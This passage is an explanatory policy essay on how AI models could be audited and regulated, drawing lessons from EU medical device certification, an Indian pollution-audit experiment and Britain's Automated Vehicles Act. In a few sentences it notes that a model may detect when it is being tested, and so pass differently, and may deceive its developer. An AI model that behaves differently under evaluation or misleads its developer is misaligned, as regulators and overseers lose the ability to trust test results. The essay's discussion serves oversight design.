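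The European Commission published benchmarks for unannounced audits of device manufacturers in 2013. EU law now requires certifiers to carry out these audits at random at least once every five years, as the consultancy Johner Institute explains. But in December 2025 the Commission proposed limiting them to cases where the certifier has a specific reason, according to Morgan Lewis' *European Commission issues proposal to simplify medical devices regulations* (2025). That would save honest manufacturers some trouble, but certifiers would also stop making unannounced audits of manufacturers whose fraud hasn't raised suspicion.

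In *Medizinprodukte*, TÜV-Verband, the certifiers' trade association, objects to the change as a danger to patients. Its members earn money from audits, so it isn't neutral. The wider reform was still open to amendment in September 2026 (Trevino, in *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform*).

Another remedy is to stop builders from choosing their auditors. PIP could take its business to any suitable certifier, so a strict certifier risked losing customers. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested an alternative in Gujarat, India, where polluting factories usually hired and paid their own auditors. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the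 pollution limit, and the factories polluted less.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much independent assignment would achieve by itself. It also had a pollution reading that a second inspector could check. An AI auditor's opinion that a model is unlikely to deceive its developer is much harder to check in this way.

For AI, surprise tests matter more than surprise office visits. A regulator can keep its test questions secret and change them often, so that developers can't train a model on the answers. But changing the questions may not help if the model detects that it is being tested. The regulator would also need to look for failures in real conversations and tasks. Like the monitor on a power plant's smokestack, this leaves developers no separate test to prepare for, but it finds problems only after release and requires access to users' data.

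Old approvals can also become misleading. EU medical device certificates last at most five years, but the Commission's proposal would generally remove the limit while keeping periodic reviews, according to the UK government's *COM 2025 1023 EU MDR EU IVDR Explanatory Memorandum*. Five years may be reasonable for a hip implant, which stays the same, but an approval for an AI model should probably lapse when something relevant changes, such as when the developer retrains the model, gives it new tools or learns of a new way to defeat its safeguards. The test should also have an expiry date, so that the regulator has to decide whether it is still worth running.

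Finally, the penalty for hiding a result has to be heavier than the penalty for reporting it. If concealment saves a company $100 million and regulators discover one case in ten, the penalty must exceed $1 billion to make concealment unprofitable on average. If whistleblower protections and compulsory records raised the discovery rate to one in two, anything above $200 million would be enough.

### Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

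Britain has tried to combine an outcome rule with several of these remedies. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles for self-driving vehicles. The principles must aim to make these vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" (quoted by Reed and colleagues).

This is a higher standard than matching the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. It is also harder to measure, since nobody keeps separate accident statistics for careful and competent drivers. If they had half as many fatal crashes per mile as drivers in general, the 275 million miles without a death in RAND's calculation would become 550 million.

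No company could drive that far before its first approval, so the Act relies on more than one check:

1. The government authorises a vehicle only if it can drive itself safely and legally. The authorisation names a company that is responsible for how the vehicle drives.
2. After approval, the government monitors how authorised vehicles perform. It can demand information, order changes, impose fines and suspend or withdraw an authorisation.
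3. Separate inspectors investigate incidents to find out what went wrong, rather than to assign blame.
4. A company commits a crime if it gives false safety information or withholds information it should have provided. The penalties are heavier if somebody dies or suffers a serious injury as a result.

Because a test before approval can't prove that a vehicle is safe enough, this design lets the government act if the first vehicles perform worse than expected, without waiting for victims to sue.

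The Act's design is promising, but how well it works is still unknown. A year after Parliament passed the Act, the government was still gathering evidence about what the safety principles should say. In June 2025 it said it aimed to have the full scheme in force in the second half of 2027. It also said companies could begin small pilots of taxi and bus services without a safety driver from spring 2026, under a separate permit scheme.

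It may also be hard to copy for general-purpose AI, because some of a model's failures leave no visible damage, whereas police usually hear about a serious car crash. Still, AI laws could adopt its continuing investigation and penalties for concealment first, because neither requires a precise definition of safety.

### Who would audit AI developers?

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, wants the US government to set mandatory standards for the most advanced models and ensure that someone independent checks them. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that the three leading developers shouldn't write the rules alone, because all three have walked back or worked around their own safety commitments over the past two years.

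ARI would have the government provide the audits at first, because no independent private market for them exists yet. Private auditors could gradually take over, but the government would approve them and could still step in. Passing an audit wouldn't protect a developer from lawsuits. This plan would avoid some of the problems in the implant scandal, but it depends on the government being able to hire enough people who understand the models.

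Reed and colleagues suspect that the best experts work for the major AI companies, and suggest that the law might require those companies to do some of the analysis. The government would then not have to build up the same scarce skills. But the builders would again be doing an important part of the checking themselves, which is what ARI wants to avoid.

ARI also wants clear procedures for stopping a release. In June 2026, according to ARI, the Trump administration in effect limited how Anthropic could release its Mythos-class models and asked OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6. ARI describes this as licensing in practice. An official who can stop a release has much more influence than one who receives a report afterwards. But without published criteria, a developer can't know what would satisfy the official, and the public can't tell whether the official acted for safety or political reasons.

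Researchers have begun to test how an audit might work. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) uses "assurance" to mean a review of both how an organisation built a system and what the system does. The reviewer identifies who was responsible for each stage, interviews them with prepared questions, grades the system against a table of good practices and writes a report with recommendations.

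Kim and colleagues tried this on software that labels business documents for a large company and on a tool that a public agency uses to allocate housing assistance. They found problems specific to each system, and they also interviewed six experts, whose views gave some support to the method's usefulness. But the researchers were testing their own method, and neither system resembled the most advanced models. They also don't try to show that better procedures cause better outcomes, which is what a lawmaker would most want to know before requiring those procedures.

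Such a review requires speaking to managers, engineers, users and people affected by the system, and examining its data, models and experimental results. For an advanced model, an auditor may also need a version without safeguards, records of how staff use the model internally, and access to its internal workings to look for signs that it recognises when it is being tested. Developers have legitimate reasons to limit this access, because a careless or dishonest auditor could leak the model or its users' conversations.

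The cost of a check depends heavily on the system. In 2021 the European Commission estimated that verifying a high-risk AI system worth about €170,000 would cost €3,000 to €7,500, or 2–4% of its value. An audit of an advanced model would surely cost far more, since METR's review of Anthropic required a team of specialists. The largest developers can afford such an audit, but the cost could be prohibitive for a small one, which is a good reason to limit the most demanding audits to the most capable models.

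### How strict should the checks be?

Coglianese and Crum would set stricter requirements for systems that could do more harm or have already caused problems. A film recommendation system might need very little oversight. A model that has leaked private data might need more frequent monitoring, or a regulator might have to approve the company's plan.

Stricter checks also stop more safe systems. Suppose regulators examine 100 models, five of them dangerous, and compare two pass marks for the same test.

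| Pass mark | Dangerous models stopped | Safe models stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 3 of 5 | 2 of 95 |
| Strict | 4.5 of 5, on average | 19 of 95 |

The strict mark stops 1.5 more dangerous models but delays 17 more safe ones. If each delay costs $50 million, the extra delays cost $850 million, so the strict mark is worth it if a dangerous release does more than about $570 million of harm on average. It is clearly worth it for a model that could help start a pandemic, and clearly not for one whose main risk is writing bad advertising copy.

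Regulators can reduce this conflict by having experts examine the models that fail a test, rather than banning those models automatically. A cheap, strict test could send 23 or 24 of the 100 models to experts, who might then clear most of the safe ones within weeks. This works only if the experts can tell safe models from unsafe ones and companies can't wear them down with appeals.

The law may also be stricter on paper than in practice. Reed and colleagues describe how outcome rules in British financial regulation and European data protection look absolute, so the reason for a failure shouldn't matter. But once regulators publish guidance, they tend to treat companies that followed it more leniently, so the duty to achieve a result becomes closer to a duty to take thorough precautions.

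That is fair to a company that did everything anyone could reasonably ask. It also gives the guidance nearly as much influence as a prescribed check, so a regulator should update it just as carefully. If a new way of defeating safeguards appears in March and the guidance doesn't cover it until December, a company could follow the guidance for nine months while its model remained easy to misuse.
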